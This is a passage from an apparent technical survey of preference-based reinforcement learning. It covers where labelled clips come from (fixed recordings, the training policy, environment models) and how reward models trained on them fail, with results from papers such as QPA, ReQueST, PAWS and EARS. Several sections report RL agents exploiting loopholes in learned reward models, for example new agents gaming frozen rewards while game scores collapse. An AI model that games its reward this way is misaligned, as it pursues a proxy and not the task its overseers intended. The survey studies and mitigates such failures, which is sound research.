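Suppose one recorded run in 1,000 takes the spoon behind the person's head, and the reward model gets every pair with such a run wrong and every other pair right. About 0.2% of random pairs include one, so the reward model is about 99.8% accurate. A policy trained on it can still keep the spoon behind the head all the time.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for leaving familiar behaviour can substitute for pessimism when the reward model is a neural network. Tien and colleagues tested such a penalty by training a second network to distinguish the labelled behaviour from that of the misguided policy, then subtracting a penalty based on its output from the reward. The penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths they tried. The policy learned to exploit errors in both networks, and performance got worse. The second network stayed fixed during policy training,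 so one that kept learning might have done better.

### When every step appears but the combination does not

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where each step comes with its reward, it can be enough for the recordings to include every action that a good policy takes in each situation. Zhan and colleagues prove that this coverage isn't enough when labels compare whole trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

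Suppose a robot takes two steps and can push off or not in each. Every recorded clip contains exactly one push, in the first step for half the clips and in the second for the rest, so pushing and not pushing both appear at each step. If people judge the two kinds of clip equally good, a push is worth the same in both steps, but that value could be positive or negative, so we can't tell from the labels whether two pushes are better than none.

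Covering whole trajectories can be much harder than covering individual actions. If the recorded policy takes the target policy's action half the time at each step, the recordings under-represent the target's actions by a factor of two per step, and a complete ten-step trajectory by a factor of 1,024. This exponential growth is the worst case, which applies when the reward model could give any total to any trajectory. A reward model with a few features can generalise from partial matches, so its coverage coefficient may be much smaller.

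Newer theory partly changes the question by letting the learner gather its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves guarantees for an agent that explores and sees only a total reward at the end of each attempt. It extends these guarantees to learning from preferences, which takes the same order of data. The loss for preferences needs an extra term, again because comparisons reveal only differences between trajectories.

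For the offline setting, *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace and Schölkopf, 2024) proposes using a learned model of the environment to generate new clips for labelling. The method's guarantee still depends on how well the original recordings cover the best policy.

### Misleading patterns in fixed recordings

Fixed recordings can contain a pattern that predicts the labels but is irrelevant to the task. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six grid-world tasks to study this. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

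The standard method was unreliable on these tasks. In one version, with a row of lava to cross, its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Performance depended mainly on how many runs learned the misleading goal. Runs of the same experiment could therefore learn different reward functions, as expected when the labels fit more than one.

Chen and colleagues' own method uses labels to place selected trajectories in a complete ranking, choosing those whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model. It raised the average on the lava task to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. It also had the highest average on four of the other five tasks, although with five runs per task the statistical evidence is modest. Selection can help only if the recordings include some exceptions. In the version with moving obstacles, for example, an agent sometimes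 has to stop away from the goal, and a label on such a trajectory is evidence against still water as the explanation.

If the pattern has no exceptions in the recordings, selecting different pairs from them does not help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with a simulated robot arm that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training clips for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, and the test swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models trained on images ranked the test pairs correctly.

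| Task | Original colours | Swapped colours | Swapped, trained on all four tasks | Swapped, four tasks with stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.533 | 0.960 |
| Push | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Place | 0.980 | 0.460 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.053 | 0.587 | 0.980 |

On Pull, the reward model went from ranking every pair correctly to getting about 95% of them wrong, which means it had learned the colour almost perfectly. The effect was weaker when the input was a list of measurements instead of images. In a separate test with measurements as input, increasing the labels from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods that didn't make full use of stated reasons.

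Training one reward model on all four tasks helped considerably and required no new kind of label. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so no single colour explained all the preferences. However, the model also received a description of each task, so it could still learn a different colour rule for each. This may be why the improvement was incomplete.

In the last column, each label comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation of clips. Training then fits the preference using differences along that direction and penalises differences in reward from everything else. For the hopping robot, a labeller who said "because it is faster" would give evidence against rewarding knee bending without seeing a squat.

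When only a quarter of the labels came with reasons, accuracy on the swapped Pick task with measurements as input was still 0.783, compared with 0.540 for the standard method. However, a program supplied both the labels and the reasons, so they were always correct. People may give vague reasons or fail to notice what drove their choice.

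## Clips from the policy in training

Since the labels have to cover a policy that doesn't exist yet, an obvious response is to keep labelling while the policy trains, and to take each new batch of clips from whatever the policy is doing at the time. The case for this rests on three premises:

1. People can label only a tiny part of an agent's behaviour.
2. A reward model is accurate mainly on behaviour like that in its labelled clips.
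3. A policy improves through the rewards in the situations it visits, so errors in other situations do little harm.

If all three are true, labels should follow the policy.

Labels are scarce compared with behaviour. The 6,800 labels in Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.7%. But labels aren't necessarily expensive. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run. A project that can afford many more labels has less reason to ration them.

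*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows how reward models can be less accurate outside their training data. It trained reward models directly on the true rewards in an expert's play, without comparisons. In a grid world with an extra goal, one model predicted almost no reward for reaching a goal. Policies trained on that model still did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but the paper attributes this to luck. In another variant, with an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would earn a true return of zero.

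The premise about visited situations is only partly true, because the reward model also has to be right somewhat beyond the situations the policy usually visits. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour, but PEBBLE and many later methods also train the policy on stored experience, so wrong rewards for old behaviour can still distort what it learns. A policy also improves by shifting towards things it rarely does that are better than what it usually does, which requires accurate rewards for rare behaviour.

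### Labelling only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the labels come from the beginning of training. They used 700 scripted labels per run on the robot tasks and about 5,000 on Atari. The policies did poorly. As they changed, they reached situations that the early clips had not shown, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour.

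In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses most points, so its clips probably contained many missed balls and few winning shots. A reward model trained on these clips could learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that beating the opponent is good. The early clips also would not have shown such long rallies, so nobody could mark one as worse than a winning shot.

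Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to give feedback throughout training. Their test more directly supports a weaker claim, that labels on untrained play are not enough, because it did not include a fixed set of clips with a wider range of skill. T-REX used such a set and succeeded in most games without any later labels.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on labels collected throughout one agent's successful training run could train another agent. For each game, they froze the reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

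The new agent had a fully fitted reward model from its first step, but it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found loopholes in the learned reward, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

The original agent trained on a series of 500 versions of the reward model, each for 100,000 steps, so it never trained on the finished model for a whole run. When it started to exploit a loophole, clips of the exploit soon reached the labeller, and later versions could score that behaviour lower. The finished model therefore contains corrections for the loopholes that this agent exploited. A new agent tries things in a different order and may find a loophole that the first agent never reached, and if the model is frozen, new labels can't correct it.

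Some loopholes were possible because the reward models timed their rewards poorly. They usually matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25. A model could, for example, give reward slightly before the agent picks up a key. This makes little difference to an agent that goes on to take the key, but another agent might learn to hover in front of it.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports a simpler case in a grid with two rooms. The agent earns reward for staying in one room, so the original policies mostly stayed there and the clips showed little of the other room. A single neural network sometimes predicted high rewards in the unfamiliar room. Some new agents trained on its predictions did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks' predictions, the false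 rewards were smaller and every new agent did at least as well as the original policy. The original policies did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the problem.

When labels are collected on clips from a policy as it trains, they can also include too few examples of how an untrained agent behaves. The same paper tested this on a simulated running robot, with 2,000 scripted comparisons collected in 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps. They fitted ten reward models at each setting and trained five new agents on each model.

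More training between rounds of labelling improved the original policies but led to worse results for new agents trained with the learned reward model. The number of labels was the same, but with long gaps between rounds, the policy was already good by the time most clips were labelled, so most clips had high returns. Shorter gaps gave clips across the whole range of returns. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted to good behaviour, so its rewards were a poor guide for new agents, which start out behaving badly. They did not see the same effect in a small grid world, so it may depend on the task.

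These failures matter a great deal to someone who plans to use the reward model later to train a larger network or a different robot, but less to someone who wants only the first policy and will discard the reward model.

### Query-policy misalignment

Even when labelling continues throughout training, the clips may not match the policy's current behaviour, because many methods draw pairs from a store that includes the behaviour of earlier policies. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. They use "query-policy misalignment" to mean that the clips sent to the labeller lie outside the current policy's visitation distribution, so the answers provide little information about the situations that policy encounters.

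Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must cross an open square from the point (1, 1) to (10, 10). It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. A scripted labeller compares five-step clips and gives only eight labels in the whole run. They ran PEBBLE with three selection rules: uniform sampling, disagreement between reward models, and sampling from recent behaviour only.

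Uniform sampling and disagreement-based sampling mostly picked clips from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent clips gave much better performance. The reward model fitted to recent clips did not match the true reward everywhere, but it pointed the agent towards the goal and discouraged detours more strongly than the true reward did.

The full method, QPA, usually draws its pairs at random from the ten most recent trajectories. Hu and colleagues motivate it with a bound on how wrongly the algorithm values the current policy's actions. Let γ now stand for the discount factor, the number just below 1 by which the algorithm multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Then

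average value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's error, and α is the error the algorithm adds when it estimates long-term value. Both are averages over the situations the current policy visits, so reward errors elsewhere do not affect the bound. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step contributes at most 1 to the value error.

The bound covers only how well the algorithm evaluates the current policy, and doesn't guarantee that the policy will improve. QPA relies on its training algorithm to encourage improvement by rewarding some randomness in the policy's actions. When Hu and colleagues removed this reward, performance got worse.

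Hu and colleagues also tested whether reserving some labels for older behaviour helps. One version of QPA drew 20% of its pairs from the entire stored history, and another drew 50%. On simulated walking and running tasks, both did worse than the version that used only recent clips. They argue that searching the history finds high-reward behaviour only by chance, while labels on recent clips reliably help the policy make its next improvement.

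This is good evidence about how to improve the current policy with few labels. It is weaker evidence against older clips in general, because the test measured only the return of the policy in training. Older clips might have helped a new agent trained on the finished reward model, as in the frozen-reward experiments, but the test could not detect this. QPA also favours recent experience when it trains the policy, which probably makes labels on older behaviour less useful than in another method.

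### How much of the improvement comes from the clips

QPA changes two parts of PEBBLE besides the choice of clips. It takes half the experience used to train the policy from the recent trajectories, whereas PEBBLE samples uniformly from everything stored. It also cuts each labelled pair of 50-step clips into 20 pairs of shorter snippets and gives every snippet pair the original label.

Hu and colleagues ran two tests to separate the effects of these changes. In the first, they changed only the choice of clips. PEBBLE improved considerably on three walking and running tasks, and the current policy was much more likely to take the actions in the labelled clips. In the second, they added the changes one at a time. The choice of clips helped by itself, but they call its combination with the replay change essential to the method's success. The replay change alone helped slightly on some tasks,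 and the snippets helped on most.

The size of the effect remains somewhat uncertain. PEBBLE chose pairs on which three reward models disagreed, while QPA chose at random among recent clips, so the comparison may combine the effects of recency and selection method. The navigation example isolates recency better because recent clips also beat uniform sampling there. PEBBLE's settings list a selection store of only 100 trajectories, so the comparison with PEBBLE may have been between the last ten trajectories and the last hundred.

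The results for different numbers of labels help test the argument from scarcity. The table shows average returns over five runs with scripted labels. QPA in the table includes all three changes.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
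| Running robot | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| Running robot | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Running robot | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |

On the walking task, QPA's lead shrinks from 467 points with 60 labels to 291 with 150. On the running task, the lead is also largest with the fewest labels. One would expect this if following the policy matters mostly because labels are scarce.

On three robot-arm tasks with 2,000 or 3,000 labels, QPA's success rate was only five to seven percentage points above PEBBLE's. The standard deviation across runs was often around 40 points, so those differences could easily be due to chance. In a small test with 100 human labels on the running task, QPA again did better than PEBBLE.

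### What the current policy does not show

A policy that has settled on one way of acting produces clips that look nearly the same. When Hu and colleagues shortened the store to five trajectories, performance did not always improve, possibly because clips from so few trajectories were too similar to be informative. They used the last 30 or 60 trajectories for the arm tasks.

Keeping old labels in the training set doesn't solve this problem, because new labels still go to near-identical pairs, as they did with QPA in the PB² maze experiment. Exploration before labelling makes the pool of clips more varied only at the start. Ni and colleagues' exploration bonus partly solves the problem, because it keeps supplying more diverse clips during training.

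Another solution is to take only one clip in each pair from the current policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed, hand-written reward and learn a correction to it. One of their rewards for a pandemic simulator leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so a policy trained on it keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low. In most of their tasks, each comparison pairs a whole run of the current policy with a whole run of a fixed reference policy.

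They then replaced half of these pairs with pairs in which both runs came from the current policy. This lowered early performance on the pandemic task and in a grid world, and later performance on an insulin-dosing task. On the pandemic task, though, the mixture eventually did better than the original method. A plausible explanation is that comparisons with the reference policy expose large faults early on, while comparisons within the current policy become more useful once the remaining differences are small.

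The method matched or beat its competitors even when the reference policy was randomly initialised. Random clips can therefore still be useful when paired with clips from the current policy, at least when a hand-written reward already specifies much of the task.

A more serious objection is that clips from the policy may miss rare dangers. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a robot nearly hitting a person. If people label 100 random pairs, there is only an 18% chance that any of the 200 clips shows the danger. In a navigation test in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, clips from the policy never showed the trap. Old labels help only if an earlier clip included the danger.

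Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent exploitation of the reward when people kept labelling clips throughout training. But they used simulated games, which can be restarted after a mistake. With a physical robot, the label that would correct a dangerous behaviour might arrive only after the robot has injured someone.

The reward model could also become less accurate on bad behaviour as good clips replace bad ones. Keeping old labels does help with this problem, because an early label that prefers hopping to flailing continues to constrain the reward model long after the policy has stopped flailing. Ibarz and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both keep all their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues refit their correction from scratch on every label after each round. Christiano and colleagues discarded older labels on Atari so that new ones would have enough weight, which loses some of this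 protection.

Keeping old labels can't make up for gaps in the behaviour they cover. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* stored every comparison in its running-robot experiment, but new agents trained with the resulting reward model still did badly when most comparisons showed good behaviour. Someone who plans to reuse the reward model needs enough labels on poor and middling behaviour, even if those labels barely improve the current policy.

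Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had more success with reuse. New policies trained on their corrected rewards were near-optimal on three tasks, although much longer training made performance worse on the insulin task. Every round included clips from the reference policy, which may have helped. The hand-written reward may also have given new policies sensible guidance in situations that no label covered.

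### When the labelled clips cannot follow the policy

With fixed recordings, nobody can collect new clips from the policy in training. *OPRIDE* (2026) addresses this by choosing pairs that should reveal the most about which policy is best. Much like Hu and colleagues, it objects to the usual selection rules because a pair on which reward models disagree may improve the models' predictions only for behaviour that the best policy would never show.

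One can also keep the policy near the labelled clips. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) does this and addresses another mismatch between fitting a reward model and training a policy. Most methods use the fitted model to score single steps, although comparisons of whole clips don't determine a unique reward for each step.

PAWS learns advantages instead of rewards. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. Suppose the one-legged robot crouches and then leaps, and the clip's total advantage is 2. The model could assign 1 to each action, or −1 to the crouch and 3 to the leap, without changing its prediction for the clip.

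Some methods train a policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to actions with a higher advantage. If the weight is the exponential of the advantage, a leap with an advantage of 3 counts about 55 times as much as a crouch with an advantage of −1. The policy then gets little training in the crouch that makes the leap possible.

PAWS avoids this by giving every action in a clip the same weight:

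weight = exp(total advantage of the clip / λ)

The number λ controls how evenly the method spreads weight across clips, and a small λ puts most of it on the few clips with the highest totals. Taranovic and colleagues set λ using the effective number of clips, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a clip's weight. If ten clips have equal weight and all the others have none, the effective number is ten.

PAWS was tested on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with recordings from four checkpoints of different quality. A program supplied the labels, based on how likely the best policy was to take the recorded actions. The table compares average success using weights from whole clips with average success using weights from single steps. The simple network scores each step separately, while the Transformer processes the clip as a sequence.

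| Labels | Network | Whole-clip weights | Single-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Simple | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

The choice of clips was the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how the method used the labels. A policy can therefore do badly even when the labelled clips come from suitable behaviour. The same problem could affect methods such as QPA, which train on predicted rewards for single steps, though Taranovic and colleagues did not test PAWS with online collection.

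The source of the clips probably affected the size of the improvement. Each recording came from one checkpoint, so the actions within it tended to be similar in quality. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to work better when noise affects each action separately, as in D-REX, because one clip can then contain both good and bad actions.

They also collected 50 comparisons from each of ten people on two of the tasks. On door opening, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best competing method. On button pressing, the figures were 57% and 55%.

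PAWS can only reweight behaviour that is already in the recordings, so it cannot find a much better policy outside them. The number of labels also affected how far the policy should move from the recordings. With 500 labels, performance on three of the tasks was best when the effective number of clips was 10% of the total. With 50 labels, a much larger share worked better, keeping the policy closer to the average recorded behaviour.

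## Clips made to order by a model of the environment

Suppose a delivery robot has to keep away from a stairwell at the far end of a building. An untrained policy never gets that far, and a trained one avoids the whole corridor. Neither produces a clip of the robot at the top of the stairs, so no label marks them as dangerous, and the robot may drive into them if it later starts from a different room. Loopholes in the reward model cause a similar problem, because clips from the policy being trained show a loophole only once the policy exploits it.

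A model of the environment can supply the missing clips. It predicts what each action leads to, so a program can compose a clip of the robot on the stairs while the real robot stays in its dock. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) developed this idea as a method called ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

### How ReQueST composes a clip

1. Random policies act in the environment, with nobody labelling, and a program fits a model to the recordings. The model gives the probability of each starting state, and of each next state given the current state and action.
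2. The program searches for a sequence of states and actions that scores highly on one of four objectives, then repeats the search for the other three.
3. A user labels every step of the resulting clips as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the labels, and the program returns to step 2.
5. Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts work. It chooses actions by planning ahead with both models.

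The user sorts single steps into categories instead of comparing two clips. The reward model is a group of four classifiers, and the reward for a step is the average of three fixed values, one per category, weighted by the predicted probability of each category. In a navigation task, these values were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, so even a small chance of danger can outweigh a probable success. For example, a step with probabilities of 60% good, 10% unsafe and 30% neutral gets 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.4.

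Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could in principle replace the categories. A single "unsafe" label is enough to mark a danger, but a comparison also needs a suitable second clip. If both clips show the robot falling downstairs, the labeller will probably call it a tie.

The table gives the four objectives and the clips they produced in Car Racing, a video game seen from above.

| Objective | What the clip should reveal | Clip in Car Racing |
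|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | Steps on which the four classifiers disagree | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly | The car drives along the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behaviour, which is rare in ordinary recordings | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Novelty | Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The car stands still, since it is moving in most recordings |

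Novelty is most useful early on, when disagreement between the classifiers is still a poor guide to what they have not learned.

In the navigation task, an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. The reward model started with a few labelled demonstrations that moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, and it predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first clips with high predicted reward therefore showed the agent in the far corner, well past the goal. The user labelled them neutral, and later clips with high predicted reward showed the agent inside the goal. The reward model for Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, which overshot the mouth, had much the same fault. Searching for clips with high predicted reward would probably have exposed that fault before any policy was trained on the reward model.

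### Results against real clips

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that used only real clips from the training environment. One took its clips from a policy that maximised the current predicted reward, much as in the 2017 loop, and the other took them from a random policy. Simulated users supplied all the labels.

The navigation task had a trap in the upper right of the square. During training the agent started in the lower left, near the goal, so neither baseline learned about the trap. In the test it started in the upper right and had to get around the trap. Agents trained with the baselines never succeeded. Their failure rate was 75%, which apparently counts only attempts that ended in the trap. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

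This test favours ReQueST heavily. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. The environment model was also written by hand, not learned, and each clip was a single step that could end anywhere in the square. A jump from one corner to the other is about 140 times as long as the agent's longest real step. The result is good evidence that labels in the right places matter, but it doesn't show that a model fitted to random behaviour can be used to find those places.

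Car Racing is a better test, because ReQueST had to learn its model of the environment from images and the starting states were the same in training and testing. ReQueST outperformed both baselines. The baselines' clips were less diverse and rarely showed the car off the road, so their reward models could not reliably distinguish good driving from unsafe driving.

The four objectives contributed to this result, because clips of random actions inside the same learned model led to much worse driving. When Reddy and colleagues removed one objective at a time, performance in Car Racing fell most without the low-reward clips. In the navigation task, it fell only when they removed the uncertainty clips. In a third test, recognising handwritten digits, novelty clips helped at first but later wasted labels because they kept showing similar digits. Each of these results comes from three runs.

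### Informative or realistic

A program that searches only for an informative clip may produce one that makes no sense. ReQueST therefore maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where τ is the clip, J(τ) is its score on one of the four objectives, and p(τ) is its probability under the environment model. The constant λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one candidate has a score of 5 and a log-probability of −20, and another has a score of 3 and a log-probability of −5. With λ = 0, the first wins by 5 to 3. With λ = 0.2, the second wins by 2 to 1.

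At the extreme setting in Reddy and colleagues' method, λ = ∞, the program chooses the actions but not the later states, which the model predicts. The navigation task needed λ = 0, an intermediate value was best for the digits, and λ = ∞ worked best in Car Racing. There, even high finite values gave incomprehensible clips, and the team also had to start each clip from a real recorded image.

Reddy and colleagues explain that strange clips are hard to label and of little use when the agent will meet only familiar situations. The simulated user may also have contributed. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a game's true reward doesn't apply to imagined images. It describes ReQueST's simulated user as another reward model, fitted to expert and random driving. Such a model could easily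 mislabel images unlike those it had learned from.

Realism also limits what the clips can show. If the delivery robot never reached the stairwell while it moved at random, the model has no data on stairs, so realistic clips will not show them. If it did reach the stairwell, it may have fallen. Reddy and colleagues answer that the same model can be reused for many later tasks, so such accidents need not be repeated for each one.

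Another option is to change the environment where the clip takes place. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) describes a method that generates new environments for a robot as well as new routes through them. The method samples several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, generates a route to suit each one, and asks a person to rank the routes. *CRED* (2026), a later description of the method, explains that the value of a comparison depends on the environment as well as the routes. In a town with one road, for instance, no pair of routes can show how much extra distance a person would accept for safety. In ReQueST's navigation task, ordinary clips might have shown the trap if the agent had started in the other corner during training.

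In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) give up realism almost entirely. Their method, EARS, uses language models to propose a short list of features and a likely range for each feature's total. A program then draws totals at random from those ranges, without an environment model. For pandemic rules, a labeller might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under lighter rules. Many of the sampled outcomes may be physically impossible, but the labeller's answers still constrain the feature weights.

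Drawing features independently also separates those that always rise together in real clips. With only hopping pairs from the one-legged robot, the squatting policy had an infinite coverage coefficient. If speed and knee bending instead vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 4, the average of ddᵀ has 2.67 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The coefficient is then √(16/2.67), or about 2.4, for squatting and about 3.5 for hopping.

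When the labels came from the true reward, EARS needed no more of them than a baseline that learned from real trajectories. However, programs and language models provided the labels, not people, and EARS can't reveal a danger missing from the list of features.

### Tests with people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with human data in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), using a game where the agent must eat apples without falling off a platform. To avoid random exploration, they had 20 contractors spend 160 hours in total exploring the game as safely as they could, then trained the environment model on the recordings.

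Contractors then spent ten hours using a mouse to draw "reward sketches", curves that show how well the agent is doing at each moment. They sketched 500 clips of random actions inside the model, then 200 clips that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the platform more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes.

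Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording with a fall and repeated the whole process, including the sketches. The agent's safety did not change significantly. People could apparently steer the agent away from the edge by giving its approach low scores, even though the model had no examples of a fall. This wouldn't work for dangers without visible warning signs, such as a robot dropping a porcelain cup onto a stone floor.

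Random clips generated by a model can miss important events, as real ones can. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors labelled steps as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model had almost nothing to learn from, and the agent struggled to eat even one apple. Sketches worked better because they also gave credit for getting closer to an apple.

Flaws in the environment model also affected the labels. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The reward model's error on held-out sketches was also a poor guide to how well the agent performed. One reason Rahtz and colleagues suggest is that the composed clips did not necessarily cover the situations the agent later met.

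Kazantzidis and colleagues replaced the search for clips with a person who drives inside the learned model, sometimes going off the road deliberately. They compared this with ReQueST in Car Racing, using a real labeller and the same three categories for both. The driver recorded ten episodes in five minutes. ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each 50-step clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used to train one of its best reward models.

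The person's clips also scored higher on a measure of diversity, 25.6 against 14.4. They led to higher average returns at every number of labels, although the difference between the best models could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

The driver has to know where the dangers are, which is a reasonable assumption when the danger is grass beside a road. Loopholes in a reward model are harder for a person to anticipate, so it is still useful to search for clips with high predicted reward. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few rounds of ReQueST's search after the driving.

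They also tested comparisons instead of category labels. A comparison took about 7 seconds and a category label less than 2, but after 20 minutes of labelling with each method, comparisons had produced clearly better driving. Labellers wasted some effort on imagined clips. When two people each reviewed the same 600 pairs, both skipped 172 of them, some because the images were distorted and others because the choice was unclear.

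The environment model didn't have to be very accurate. It was normally fitted to 600 recorded games. When fitted to only 25, it could barely reproduce a turn, yet the car still drove fairly well. Performance collapsed when the model was fitted to ten.

### Clips from a planner's discarded options

An agent that plans with a model already simulates many action sequences and discards most of them. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) use these simulated sequences as clips for comparison. Their planner samples a set of action sequences, predicts the outcome of each and keeps the few with the highest predicted reward. It then samples new sequences close to those and repeats the process several times before the agent acts.

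The program saves candidate clips from every round, because pairs from the last round alone would be too similar to judge. Clips from early rounds are close to random, while those from the last round show what the reward model currently favours, so the labeller soon sees any behaviour it wrongly rewards. The saved clips resemble those from a series of checkpoints, except that their order depends on predicted reward, which may be wrong.

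Liu and colleagues compared their method, MoP-RL, with PEBBLE, giving both the same number of error-free scripted labels on each task. The table lists how many runs in the environment each method used.

| Task | Method | Runs before labelling | Runs during labelling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, from coordinates | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
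| Maze, from images | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, from images | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Itch scratching | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Return of −46 |
| Itch scratching | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Return of −27 |

Once it has a model of the environment, MoP-RL needs far fewer runs than PEBBLE, but on two of the three tasks it used more runs in total. On those two, it saves runs only if the model is reused, for example to learn the preferences of several people. Unlike MoP-RL, PEBBLE has no planner, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the clips.

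Liu and colleagues also ran D-REX inside the learned model, where a noisy policy can do no damage. With ten demonstrations, ranking by noise raised success in the image maze from 25% to 69% without further runs in the environment.

UBP2, the planner of Nabail and colleagues, uses a model of the environment to simulate courses of action and decide where the agent should go, but the labeller sees only clips of what the agent then did. The clips are therefore free of distorted images. UBP2 also needs no recordings in advance, but the agent has to reach a danger before anyone can label it, which rules the method out for the stairwell unless a simulator is available.

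Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted labels. Its success rate, averaged over a million training steps, was 76%. The same planner without the uncertainty bonuses or the special selection rule averaged 63%, and RUNE and MRN, which don't plan, averaged 61% and 62%. These averages include the early part of training, so they reflect how fast each method learned as well as how well it performed at the end.

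The team also removed one part at a time, with five runs per task. Without the bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the average barely changed, at 75.5%. It fell to 70% without the bonus for uncertainty about what the environment will do next, and to 69% without the selection rule. More of the benefit of planning for uncertainty seems to come from learning how the environment works than from seeking out behaviour whose reward is uncertain.

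## Choosing pairs from the pool, and how long clips should be

Wherever the clips come from, a program has to choose which pairs to show the labeller. It can choose only from recorded behaviour, so if the pool has no clip of the robot at the top of the stairs, the labeller won't see one.

A rule can make rare clips more likely to reach the labeller, though. In the earlier example, a near-collision appeared in one clip in 1,000, and 100 random pairs had an 18% chance of including one. If a program draws 1,000 candidate pairs and keeps the 100 that the rule ranks highest, the candidates have an 86% chance of including a near-collision, but the labeller sees it only if its pair is among those 100.

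### How the common rules work

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compare six rules for choosing pairs. All except uniform sampling start with a large random batch of candidate pairs and keep some of them. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidates as they needed.

- **Uniform sampling** draws pairs at random and sends all of them to the labeller.
- **Disagreement** uses an ensemble, which is a group of reward models fitted separately. Each predicts the probability that the labeller will choose the first clip, and the program keeps the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance.
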